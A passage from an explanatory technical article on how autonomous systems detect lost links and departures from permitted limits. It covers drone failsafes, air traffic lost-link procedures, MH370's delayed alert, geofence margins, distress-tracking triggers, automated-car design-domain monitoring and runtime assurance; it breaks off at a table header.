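| Lost | Lost | Starts its fallback when the timer expires | A frozen position, with no sign that the fallback has started |
| Intermittent | Intermittent | May start and cancel its fallback several times | Short gaps in the data, perhaps too brief to raise an alert |

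A drone owner describes the second case in *Failsafe Changes*, a discussion on ArduPilot's user forum. His drone kept reporting that it had lost the ground station while his own screen was still updating. He suspected that his radio sent fewer packets than the software expected. A reply suggested that the timeout might be too short for that radio and advised him to switch the check off for now. That would stop the false alarms, but the drone would no longer react if it really lost the ground station.

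A better remedy is for each end to report the last message it received. If the aircraft's status messages include the number of the latest heartbeat it received, a pilot with a working downlink can see within a second or two that the uplink has failed. The ground station's heartbeats can likewise include the number of the latest status message it received, so that an aircraft with a working uplink can detect that the downlink has failed.

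When the control link fails in both directions, neither report gets through. The pilot then has to use the programmed timeout to estimate when the aircraft started its fallback. The estimate can be wrong, because a single heartbeat message that reached the aircraft would have restarted its timer without the pilot knowing.

A link may also deteriorate for some time before it fails. A NASA study of large uncrewed aircraft by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describes a "decision time", the longest that a link can stay degraded before the aircraft must declare it lost. A 2020 working paper for a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set the default at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.

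At 160 knots, the cruising speed of the small cargo plane in the NASA study, an aircraft covers 1.3 nautical miles in 30 seconds and nearly 11 in 240 seconds. The longer decision time keeps brief dropouts from causing false alarms, and the emptier airspace away from airports leaves more room for the delay. Until the decision time expires, the pilot may already know that the link is failing, but the aircraft does not signal the problem to controllers.

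### Code 7400 and the pre-programmed route

A transponder is an aircraft radio that answers radar with a four-digit code. When a suitably equipped uncrewed aircraft detects that its control link is lost, its transponder switches to 7400, which the FAA reserved for this purpose in 2016. Small drones usually carry no transponder, so air traffic controllers learn of their lost links only if somebody calls.

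The notice told controllers who saw the code to look up the aircraft's lost-link procedure, coordinate with others so the aircraft could follow it and, when possible, tell their supervisor. If the aircraft deviated from the procedure, they were to apply emergency rules. The procedure had to give at least the route, the altitudes, the points where the aircraft would circle and the arrangements for communication. It also had to name places where the operator could deliberately end the flight if the aircraft could not be recovered.

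These details varied by aircraft, and controllers needed them in simple form at their desks. Some aircraft could not send the new code. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, still sent 7600, the general code for radio failure, so controllers could not tell from the code alone that it had no pilot on board.

After the code appears, the aircraft normally stays on its existing route for a while before turning onto the lost-link route. Controllers cannot redirect it, so they use this time to find out where it is going and move other aircraft out of its way. If the link recovers, the pilot and the controllers still have to agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its flight plan.

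### How much warning controllers need

Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested how long this takes in a study for the FAA, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*. Ten working controllers directed simulated high-altitude traffic in airspace modelled on part of northern California's. Each worked through 14 scenarios of about half an hour without the assistant who often shares the job. In 13 scenarios an uncrewed aircraft lost its link, and in 12 of those it later turned onto a new route.

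The researchers varied two delays. Controllers learned the aircraft's new route one or four minutes after code 7400 appeared, and the aircraft turned two or four minutes after that. The researchers also varied how controllers received the route: by radio from the remote pilot, on paper from a supervisor, or on their screens, sent by software and ready to accept.

Controllers have to enter a changed route into the air traffic computer. The entry notifies neighbouring controllers and lets the software predict conflicts with other aircraft on the new route. Until then, the software bases its predictions on the old route. The table gives the average time from receiving the route to the first and final entries, and the controllers' ratings of each method.

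| How the route arrived | First entry | Final entry | Effectiveness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out by the pilot | 105 seconds | 228 seconds | 5.0 |
| On paper | 43 seconds | 110 seconds | 5.6 |
| Through software | 58 seconds | 63 seconds | 8.8 |

Controllers had only two minutes between receiving the route and the aircraft's turn, and they often did not finish entering it in time. When the pilot read out the route, the average final entry took nearly twice the time available. When the route came on paper, the average final entry was made just ten seconds before the turn, so a controller only slightly slower than average was late. Software delivery left the most time, but one controller never entered the route because he did not notice the small "T" on his screen that indicated it had arrived. Thompson and colleagues recommend adding a sound or a blinking indicator.

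Controllers completed nearly all their entries within seven minutes, although the slowest took more than ten. The researchers conclude that controllers need at least four minutes before the turn, and suggest that about seven would give them the best chance of being ready.

The ratings give less clear guidance than these timings. Controllers said they wanted to know the aircraft's intentions as soon as possible, but they rated overall safety at 6.9 out of 10 with a one-minute wait and 8.5 with a four-minute wait when the pilot read out the route. Some said one minute left them too little time to prepare after seeing the code, and the long message occupied a busy radio frequency. The report's abstract recommends giving controllers the information within two minutes, a delay the simulation did not test, but its recommendations call four minutes acceptable.

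Controllers may need longer in real operations, because the participants knew the delays before each scenario and never had more than one lost-link aircraft at a time. Some said the traffic put them under less pressure than their normal work. The simulation also does not show whether late entries lead to dangerous encounters. Aircraft came too close to each other only three times, and none of those encounters involved the aircraft that had lost its link.

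An aircraft can travel far during these stages. Suppose it waits four minutes before declaring the link lost, controllers learn the route a minute later, and the aircraft turns seven minutes after that. At 330 knots, the simulated jet's cruising speed, it travels 66 nautical miles in those 12 minutes.

The route can start at a named point or after a fixed number of minutes. Thompson and colleagues chose named points, because controllers then know exactly where the aircraft will turn and can enter the new route once. With a fixed number of minutes, the turning point is uncertain and controllers may have to correct the entry several times. But if the link fails just before a named point, controllers get almost no warning, so the procedure also needs a rule for when to use a later point.

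### Which route a lost-link aircraft should follow

RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, published DO-400 in 2023. It proposes standard lost-link procedures for every phase of a flight in US airspace and sets out what the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controllers should each do. As Sakakeeny and colleagues paraphrase it, an aircraft that loses its link while arriving should do the following:

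1. Continue to the last point for which it has clearance.
2. If it is already on a standard arrival route, complete that route.
3. Fly to the starting point of the published approach in its flight plan.
4. Follow the approach and land.

The main advantage is that controllers would no longer have to look up a different procedure for each aircraft. The 2020 ICAO paper proposes a similar procedure for arrivals, adapted from the rules for crewed aircraft with failed radios, so controllers would already be used to the behaviour.

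A predictable route can still bring an uncrewed aircraft too close to other traffic. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 flights of a small uncrewed cargo plane into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas. They replayed the recorded tracks of about 4,700 flights from one morning in January 2022 around it. Because the recorded aircraft could not react, the researchers counted any that came within three nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the cargo plane as aircraft that would have had to move.

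For flights from Shreveport, to the east, the standard lost-link procedure led straight over Dallas Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The median flight came too close to six other aircraft, compared with five on its normal route. A detour around the busy airspace reduced the median to three, the same as on the standard lost-link routes from the other three directions.

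These results come from one airport on one morning, and they assume that the link failed before the plane joined an arrival route. The number of close encounters also varied widely between flights at different times on the same route, in the most extreme case from none to eight. The Shreveport result is still a good reason to check the standard route at each busy airport before flights begin, and to program a detour where that route crosses heavy traffic. The ICAO paper also acknowledges that some airspace may need its own procedures.

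DO-400's arrival procedure is of little use to delivery drones, which do not fly published approaches to airports. The FAA is preparing Part 108 for such drones, a rule covering flights beyond the pilot's sight. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent the final text to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. The review was still open in early December, and the legal deadline for issuing the rule is 7 December, according to Ryan. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, indicated that the final rule would closely follow what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

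The proposed version would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. This matters when a drone loses its control link, because its pilot can no longer steer it away from aircraft that its own equipment does not detect.

### When a crewed aircraft goes silent

A silent crewed aircraft usually has an ordinary problem, such as a radio tuned to the wrong frequency, and its pilots can still fly and land it. Air traffic services therefore escalate in stages. ICAO's Annex 11, the international standard for these services, defines three emergency phases. For an aircraft that has stopped communicating, the main triggers are these:

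| Phase | When it begins |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 30 minutes after a message was due or after the first failed attempt to make contact, whichever is earlier; or when the aircraft is 30 minutes overdue at its destination |
| Alert | When further calls and inquiries bring no news; or when an aircraft with clearance to land has not landed within five minutes of the expected time and remains out of contact |
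| Distress | When wider inquiries also fail and the aircraft is probably in distress; or when its fuel must have run out |

The uncertainty phase begins when the 30-minute limit expires, and controllers should notify a rescue coordination centre as soon as it does. Annex 11 sets no fixed time for moving from uncertainty to alert, or from alert to distress, when inquiries bring no news, so someone has to judge that the inquiries have failed.

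That judgement took hours in the case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. The *Safety Investigation Report* (2018), by Malaysia's official investigation team, documents the sequence of events. Times are given in Malaysian time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:19 | The crew sends its last radio message as Kuala Lumpur hands the flight over to controllers in Ho Chi Minh City |
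| 01:21 | The aircraft's symbol disappears from Kuala Lumpur's radar display |
| 01:39 | Ho Chi Minh City asks Kuala Lumpur where the aircraft is |
| Shortly after 02:00 | The airline's operations centre places the aircraft in Cambodian airspace |
| 03:30 | The airline explains that its position was only a projection |
| 05:30 | Kuala Lumpur activates the rescue coordination centre |
| 06:32 | The rescue coordination centre issues a distress message |

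The first delay came at the handover. Controllers expected the aircraft at the transfer point at 01:22. Under the agreement between the two control centres, Ho Chi Minh City should have alerted Kuala Lumpur if it had no contact within five minutes of that time, but it took 17 minutes to do so. During a handover, the centre that has just released an aircraft no longer expects to hear from it, so detection depends on the receiving centre noticing that the aircraft has not called.

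The airline's information then made the silence harder to recognise. Its flight-tracking display kept showing the aircraft moving along the planned route, although it was receiving no new positions. A frozen position would at least have suggested that the data had stopped. Such a display needs to show the age of the last real report and mark every later position as an estimate.

By the 30-minute rule, the uncertainty phase should have begun by about 01:52. The distress message was sent four hours and 40 minutes later, more than five hours after the last radio call. Evidence from other systems indicated that the aircraft was still flying. Malaysian military radar had recorded it turning back across the peninsula, but the military took it for a friendly aircraft and did not intercept it. The missing aircraft's satellite terminal also kept answering automatic checks from a ground station, and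 sent its last signal at 08:19. These replies worked like heartbeat signals, but no controller was monitoring them.

Since 2018, ICAO standards have required airlines to track their large aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where controllers receive positions less often. This tracking and the automatic distress triggers on newer airliners make the alarm less dependent on one control centre noticing that an aircraft has not called.

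### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft millions of kilometres away has to detect a broken uplink by itself, because if its receiver fails, its operators cannot send the command to switch to a spare. Many spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats the uplink as broken and tries to restore contact. It may switch to another receiver, use a different antenna or turn the spacecraft to point its antenna towards Earth. It then waits for a command and, if none comes, tries the next combination.

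The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or the operators have sent nothing. In April 1978 the operators of NASA's Voyager 2 neglected to send it a command for a week, and the timer ran out. The spacecraft switched from its working receiver to the spare, which turned out to have a fault that kept it from following changes in the frequency of the signal from Earth. When the software later switched back, the main receiver soon failed permanently. The operators then had to wait another week for the timer to run out again and return the spacecraft to the spare. Ever since, they have had to calculate the exact frequency the faulty receiver can pick up.

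The false alarm started a risky and unnecessary sequence of switching, though it did not cause the fault in the spare receiver. Operators can prevent such alarms by sending a harmless command at regular intervals as a heartbeat. They also have to set the timer longer than any planned silence. For example, controllers stop sending commands to spacecraft at Mars for about two weeks when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, so a seven-day timer would run out on a healthy spacecraft.

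A timeout of days would be useless for an aircraft, but a spacecraft coasting between planets can often wait that long without harm. Waiting is riskier shortly before a manoeuvre that cannot be postponed, such as firing the engine to enter orbit. If the receiver fails three days before the manoeuvre, a seven-day timer may run out too late to help. Operators therefore load the commands onto the spacecraft well in advance, so that it can carry out the manoeuvre even if the link fails.

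## Permitted limits and the margin needed to catch a departure in time

An aircraft can lose its control link without leaving the area where it is allowed to fly, or leave that area while the link still works. To catch a departure in time, a monitor needs a numerical limit and must react while the aircraft still has room to stop before crossing it.

### Turning a permission into a test

Software cannot check a limit such as "stay over the farm", even though a pilot understands it. The UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* tells drone operators applying for permission to give the coordinates of their flight area, either as a centre point with a radius or as a polygon, to state its vertical extent, and to explain how they chose its size.

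For a circular geofence, the software compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. For a polygon, it can draw a straight line outwards from the drone and count how many sides the line crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The software also checks the drone's height. A good monitor also calculates the distance to the nearest side, because an inside-or-outside test gives no warning until the drone has crossed the boundary.

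Limits on speed and attitude (an aircraft's pitch and bank angles) are simpler to test, because each test compares one reading with one number. An operational design domain is harder to test. It is the set of road, weather, traffic and other conditions for which a manufacturer designs an automated vehicle, and all of them must hold at once. A car might be allowed to drive itself only on a mapped motorway, below 130 km/h, with visible lane markings and no more than light rain. To test for "light rain", an engineer must first choose a measurement to represent it, such as how far the cameras can see.

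A monitor checks only the limit as written, which may not be what the operator intended. If the operator draws a drone's boundary on the wrong side of a road, the drone can fly over a school without raising an alarm.

### Why a monitor has to react before the limit

Suppose a drone flies straight at its geofence, and its software orders a stop when the estimated position reaches the boundary. The drone may already be outside, because the estimate can be several metres out. It then continues at full speed while the software processes the reading and the motors respond, and it needs more room to brake. The margin has to cover all of this:

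**margin = *e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)**

Here *e* is the largest position error the designer allows for, *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay and *a* is the deceleration. The last term is the braking distance. A drone that slows steadily from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*a*).

A drone flying at 15 metres a second, with 3 metres of error, 1 second of delay and 5 m/s² of braking, needs a margin of 3 + 15 + 22.5 = 40.5 metres. If the monitor reacts only at the boundary, the drone could stop 40.5 metres outside it. The table shows how the margin changes when one condition changes.

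| Condition | Position error | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 m | 15 m | 22.5 m | 40.5 m |
| Braking at 2.5 m/s² | 3 m | 15 m | 45 m | 63 m |
| Tailwind that raises speed over the ground to 25 m/s | 3 m | 25 m | 62.5 m | 90.5 m |
| Pilot gives the command, for a delay of 5 seconds | 3 m | 75 m | 22.5 m | 100.5 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 3 m | 30 m | 90 m | 123 m |

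Doubling the speed roughly triples the margin, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Checks against false alarms also increase the margin. If the software receives five positions a second and waits for two more readings to confirm the first, the delay grows by 0.4 seconds and the margin by 6 metres.

The margin reduces the area where the drone can work. In a field 200 metres square, a 40.5-metre margin on every side leaves 35% of the area. At half the speed, the margin falls to about 16 metres and leaves 70%.

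The monitor can avoid some of this loss by recalculating the margin during the flight. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe speed towards a boundary at distance *d*:

***v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*d* − *e*)) − *at***

With the same error, delay and braking, the drone can approach at up to 8.9 metres a second when it is 20 metres from the boundary, and up to 4.7 metres a second when it is 10 metres away. A drone flying parallel to the boundary can stay closer, but the monitor has to allow for a sudden turn towards the boundary.

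A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. At 15 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, its turning circle has a radius of about 40 metres, so it travels that far towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it, compared with the 22.5 metres the multi-rotor drone needed to brake. The margin rises to 58 metres, even if the aircraft banks instantly.

The formula assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay and then brakes normally. If a fault makes it accelerate towards the boundary at 3 m/s² during the one-second delay, the margin has to be 52 metres. If the 3 metres used for *e* is the accuracy the navigation system achieves 95% of the time, one position in 20 has a larger error.

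A broken position sensor can produce an error of any size. In the Salisbury Plain flight, for example, a faulty navigation module led a drone through its geofence. A wider margin helps only if the designer can put an upper limit on the error. Otherwise the monitor needs a second source of position that does not share the fault.

### The zones around a drone's flight

Regulators build margins like this into the airspace and ground around a flight. JARUS, an international group of experts from aviation authorities and industry, wrote the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) as a method for deciding whether a drone operation is safe enough to approve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out the method's ten steps for operators under EU rules. It divides the surroundings of a flight into the following zones, from the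 inside outwards.

| Zone | Purpose | What the crew does when the drone is there |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | Follows standard procedures |
| Contingency volume | Room to recover from a departure | Brings the drone back to the flight geography or ends the flight safely |
| Ground risk buffer | Ground on which a drone that has left the contingency volume should come down | Carries out emergency procedures, such as terminating the flight |
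| Adjacent area | Ground where a runaway drone might crash | Has no approval to plan flights here |

The operational volume consists of the flight geography and the contingency volume. If the monitor reacts when the drone's estimated position crosses the edge of the flight geography, the 40.5 metres from the example have to fit inside the contingency volume.

The flight geography needs some spare room too. JARUS asks operators to allow for deviations from the planned path, map errors and delays when they draw its outer boundary. *SORA risk assessment*, from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, also lists the accuracy of the navigation system. Position error therefore requires extra room on both sides of the boundary. The room inside keeps a drone on its proper route from raising false alarms, while the room outside covers a drone that is further out than its position estimate shows.

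Emergency procedures should start as soon as the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume. This monitor can react exactly at the limit only because the ground risk buffer lies beyond it. The crew can start the procedures earlier if the drone has an unrecoverable fault, such as a loss of propulsion.

The 1:1 rule is a simple way to size the buffer, making it as wide as the drone's height above the ground. In its slides, EASA also allows a more precise calculation that accounts for wind, delays, the drone's performance and the behaviour of equipment such as a parachute.

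The right buffer width depends on how the drone comes down. If its motors stop at a height of 100 metres while it is moving at 15 metres a second, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels about 68 metres horizontally, ignoring air resistance. A 100-metre buffer contains it, even with a one-second delay before the motors stop. At 30 metres a second it would travel about 135 metres, so the operator could not rely on the 1:1 rule without showing that air resistance would keep it within the buffer.

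A parachute softens the impact but can let the drone drift further. At a descent rate of 5 metres a second, the same drone takes 20 seconds to come down, and a wind of 8 metres a second carries it 160 metres. A buffer based on the planned height also fails if the drone climbs out of control, as the Goodwood aircraft did.

### How strong the containment has to be

Containment is the combination of equipment and procedures that keeps a drone within its operational volume and ground risk buffer. SORA sets low, medium and high levels of robustness for it. The level depends on the drone's size and speed, how reliably the operation stays under control, and who might be hurt if the drone escapes.

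The operator first works out how far a runaway drone could get. The adjacent area extends as far as the drone would fly in three minutes at maximum speed, but never less than 5 km or more than 35 km. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres a second would cover 2.7 km, so the 5 km minimum applies. At 30 metres a second, the distance is 5.4 km.

The operator then finds the average population density of that area and checks for large outdoor gatherings within 1 km of the operational volume. The table gives the required containment for a drone up to 3 metres across and slower than 35 metres a second, where buildings would shelter many of the people below. SAIL, the specific assurance and integrity level, runs from I to VI. A higher SAIL means stricter safety requirements, so loss of control should be rarer.

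| SAIL | Under 5,000 people per km², gatherings under 40,000 | Under 50,000 people per km², gatherings under 40,000 | Any density, gatherings of 40,000 to 400,000 | Any density, gatherings over 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Out of scope |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Out of scope |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Operations with the strictest requirements need the least containment because they should lose control less often, which leaves less risk for the geofence and the means of ending the flight to remove. "Out of scope" means that the operator has to move the flight, raise its SAIL or seek approval by another route.

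Medium and high containment also require a more accurate calculation of the ground risk buffer. If this makes the buffer wider, the operator has to check whether it now covers more people, which can raise the risk class of the whole operation. The operator can instead shrink the flight area to make room for the wider buffer.

The method uses the average population density because it assumes that a runaway drone flies in a random direction for a random time. That assumption is weaker for a drone that drifts with a steady wind towards the only town nearby. Applicants can also manipulate the average, and JARUS warns authorities to look out for those who add land they do not intend to use to the operational volume to change who counts as living in the adjacent area.

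### Distress signals that start without the crew

The international tracking rules that followed the loss of MH370 require a distress signal that starts automatically, so that an airliner in trouble reports its position while it still can. ICAO defines distress as a state that may result in an accident if nobody corrects it. The detection system therefore has to detect the danger before a crash, using measurements the aircraft already makes.

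ICAO's rule on autonomous distress tracking covers aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass over 27,000 kg that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024. Since 1 January 2025, these aircraft, when in distress, have had to transmit information at least once a minute from which the airline can determine their position. The equipment must start by itself and be able to keep transmitting if the aircraft's electrical system fails. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives the rule's wording in *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking*.

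Frequent reports make the search area much smaller. At 480 knots, an aircraft can travel 120 nautical miles between the 15-minute reports of normal ocean tracking, but only 8 between reports a minute apart. The area it could have reached since its last report is then 225 times smaller. ICAO aims to locate an accident site within a radius of 6 nautical miles.

EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, specified how the aircraft should recognise distress. EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Specification for In-Flight Event Detection and Triggering Criteria* (2015) is a draft of the standard known as ED-237. It lists five situations that the logic has to detect:

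- an unusual attitude from which the aircraft is unlikely to recover
- an unusual speed, including a stall or an excessive climb or descent rate
- an unusual altitude, meaning an unintended approach to terrain
- a total loss of thrust on all engines
- someone or something disabling the detection logic in flight

Under the last item, loss of the detector triggers an alarm. Otherwise, a crew member or a fault could silence the system before any other trigger was met.

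Each criterion has a persistence time, which is how long the condition must last before the signal starts. The following values for aeroplanes are examples from the appendix of the 2015 draft, not limits that every aircraft must use.

| Condition | Example threshold in the draft | Persistence time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | More than 50°, or more than 45° with a roll rate above 10° a second | 2 seconds |
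| Pitch | More than 30° nose-up or 20° nose-down, with lower thresholds if the angle is growing quickly | 2 seconds |
| Stall | Stall warning active | 1 second |
| Low speed | Below 100 knots while more than 100 feet above the ground | 2 seconds |
| Vertical speed | Climb or descent faster than 9,000 feet a minute | 2 seconds |
| Approach to terrain | Ground-proximity warning active | 1 second |
| Poor climb after take-off | Between 40 and 100 feet above the ground with both engines above 80% | 10 seconds |

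The draft's examples include no numerical threshold for total loss of thrust.

Like speed in the drone's margin, the roll and pitch rates show how soon the aircraft will reach the outer limit. An aircraft banked at 45° and rolling further at 10° a second reaches 50° in half a second. But a pilot recovering from a steep bank may also roll quickly, so a second set of criteria in the appendix counts the roll rate only if the bank is increasing. It also uses different outer limits, 60° of bank and 10,000 feet a minute.

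A persistence time of two seconds filters out brief spikes in the data but delays detection. An aircraft descending at 9,000 feet a minute loses 300 feet in that time, which matters little at 30,000 feet. Close to the ground, the same delay could use up much of the time left to send its position.

The signal also needs a cancellation rule, since a crew may regain control. The 2015 draft requires the logic to detect a return to normal flight and allows only the mechanism that started the signal to stop it, so the crew cannot manually cancel a signal started by the aircraft's own logic. The draft had not yet filled in the detailed conditions, but the published standard, EUROCAE's *MASPS for Criteria to Detect In-Flight Aircraft Distress Events To Trigger Transmission* (2016), covers both activation and cancellation.

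If the signal stopped as soon as the bank fell back below the trigger angle, an aircraft whose bank swung between 48° and 52° around that angle would start and stop the signal repeatedly. A designer can prevent this by requiring the bank to stay well below the trigger, for example under 30°, for a minute before the signal stops.

The draft cites a working-group study in which a small set of criteria detected every accident and incident in a database and, with some adjustment, produced almost no false alarms. The database listed in the draft holds 44 accidents and 24 incidents. Even if these 68 flights were a random sample of future emergencies, detecting all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 4%. The results will also look better than they should if the researchers adjusted and tested the thresholds on the same flights.

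If the equipped fleet makes 50,000 flights a day, even one false signal per 100,000 flights would give rescue centres a false signal every two days, while real distress signals would be far rarer.

For this reason, a signal alone does not count as a distress alert. Other information, or the absence of expected information, has to confirm it, according to *Autonomous Distress Tracking* (2024), a paper the United States presented to an ICAO conference. The signal goes to a shared database that can notify the airline, air traffic services and the rescue centre at the same time. In the older procedure, each organisation had to decide whether to pass the news to the next.

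The rule is not yet applied uniformly. IATA estimated that the number of aircraft in service without the required equipment could peak at around 750 during 2025, and many countries have granted exemptions or plan to. The United States notified ICAO that it would use other tracking methods, including position broadcasts received every second within the country and every two to eight seconds elsewhere. Those broadcasts are more frequent, but they do not by themselves indicate distress, and they normally stop if the aircraft's transponder loses power.

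### Sensing when a car leaves its design conditions

Unlike a drone, which crosses its geofence by moving, a car can leave its operational design domain while staying in the same lane at the same speed, because fog forms or snow covers the road markings.

Detecting a departure from permitted limits matters most when the driver is allowed to stop watching. Under a driver-assistance regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a driver must continuously supervise a driver-assistance system. An automated driving system must handle every situation that can reasonably be expected within its design domain, so only this kind of system may let the driver disengage.

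The car checks each condition against a different source of evidence. It can get the type of road and the edge of the permitted region from a map and a position estimate, and measure its own speed directly. It can use cameras to look for lane markings, cones and emergency vehicles. A rain sensor measures water on the windscreen, which is only indirect evidence of how well the car can detect its surroundings or brake.

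*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. It requires the car to check continuously for failures and to monitor its detection range, the distance at which its sensors can reliably recognise a target. Monitoring this range is useful because fog, spray and a dirty lens can all shorten it, and the car does not have to identify the cause before it reacts.

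The system sets its maximum operating speed according to the weather and the state of its sensors. By the drone's formula, a car travelling at 130 km/h with a one-second delay and 5 m/s² of braking needs about 167 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If fog reduces the detection range to 80 metres, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 85 km/h or less.

Tyre grip is harder to measure ahead of time. Sensors may detect a wet or shiny surface, but most of the information about grip comes when the tyres start to slip. From 60 km/h, a car needs 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², but 139 metres at 1 m/s², a plausible deceleration on ice. If the car detects the ice only when it brakes, a margin based on 5 m/s² will already be too short. To reduce this risk, the manufacturer can have the car slow down or hand over control whenever the temperature is near freezing,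 but this causes many false alarms on dry roads.

Sensors outside the car can provide some of the missing evidence. A 2026 European Commission amendment allows automated valet parking systems to use external infrastructure, including position markers and perception sensors. A car park is small enough to equip this way, unlike a national road network.

When a car checks many conditions, the false alarms also add up. If it checks ten conditions and each check independently gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the driver gets an unnecessary request to take over about once in 100 hours. The thresholds for stopping and restarting automation also need to be far enough apart. If the automation hands over control when visibility falls below 150 metres and becomes available again at 151, patchy fog will cause repeated handovers.

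### What the car has to do next

Regulation 157 separates events known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, from likely events whose timing is unknown, such as road works, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. Both kinds lead to a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. It may also do so after a severe failure. When a collision is imminent, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid it or make it less severe.

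A handover takes much more distance than an automatic stop. Suppose a car at 130 km/h gives its driver 10 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking, or 524 metres in total. If the point where the car will leave its design domain is known in advance, it can request the handover earlier. If it enters a fog bank without warning, it may have to drive and stop in conditions where the automation would not have been allowed to start. The manufacturer therefore has to test the fallback outside the design domain as well as within it.

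Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. Newer UN rules cover automated driving more broadly, including vehicles without a driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

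The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a global technical regulation, which signatories such as the United States have to consider bringing into national law. The US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) notes that a country can decline to do so if it explains why. The other is a draft UN Regulation, numbered 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 for the parties that have not opted out.

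Manufacturers will have to describe the design domain in detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft technical regulation, lists geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The driving requirements it quotes are general. For example, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events.

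The rules also require safe fallback strategies and controlled transitions between automated and manual driving. The manufacturer must support its claims in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. This evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach lets each manufacturer choose how to sense fog or poor grip, but the assessor must then judge whether that choice is good enough for the particular car.

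The UN working group was still refining its guidance on these questions in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal that, for operation outside the operational design domain (ODD), replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording suits cases such as heavy rain, which can put a car outside its ODD without any error by the system.

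China has set a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car that relies on a person as its fallback must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if that person fails to take over.

The UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems after they go on sale. Manufacturers can use records of handovers to find a bridge where cars repeatedly meet fog, or a threshold that causes too many false alarms. Missed detections are harder to find, because a car that fails to detect fog records an ordinary journey unless something else goes wrong.

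## An independent monitor that can take over

A monitor that reacts in time is useful only if something can then bring the system back within its limits. A driver or pilot can sometimes do this, but many systems have nobody close enough to intervene. Runtime assurance gives the job to a second controller. It combines four parts:

- a capable controller whose behaviour engineers have not fully verified, such as a neural network that steers a car
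- a simpler backup controller, which they have verified for a stated range of conditions
- a runtime monitor that decides whether the capable controller can safely stay in charge
- a switch that gives control to the backup when it can't

The backup does not have to finish the task. If it stops a delivery robot at the side of the path, the parcel arrives late but nobody gets hurt.

### The Simplex architecture

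Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Industrial plants often kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could cause an expensive shutdown. With Simplex, a plant could try new software while the old, trusted controller remained ready to take over. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

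In a simple example, a fast but complicated program sorts a list of numbers, and a short program checks that the result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. If either check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list instead. The user always gets a sorted list, even if the fast program has bugs.

Vehicles are harder to protect because a car cannot undo a bad steering command and try again. The monitor has to check each command, or the situation the vehicle is getting into, while the backup can still bring the vehicle to safety.

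### The components in the aircraft standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) applies this architecture to aircraft. It gives manufacturers a way to use software that they cannot certify by traditional methods. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the components as they stood in the draft of that edition. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary cargo drone.

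| Component | Task | In a cargo drone |
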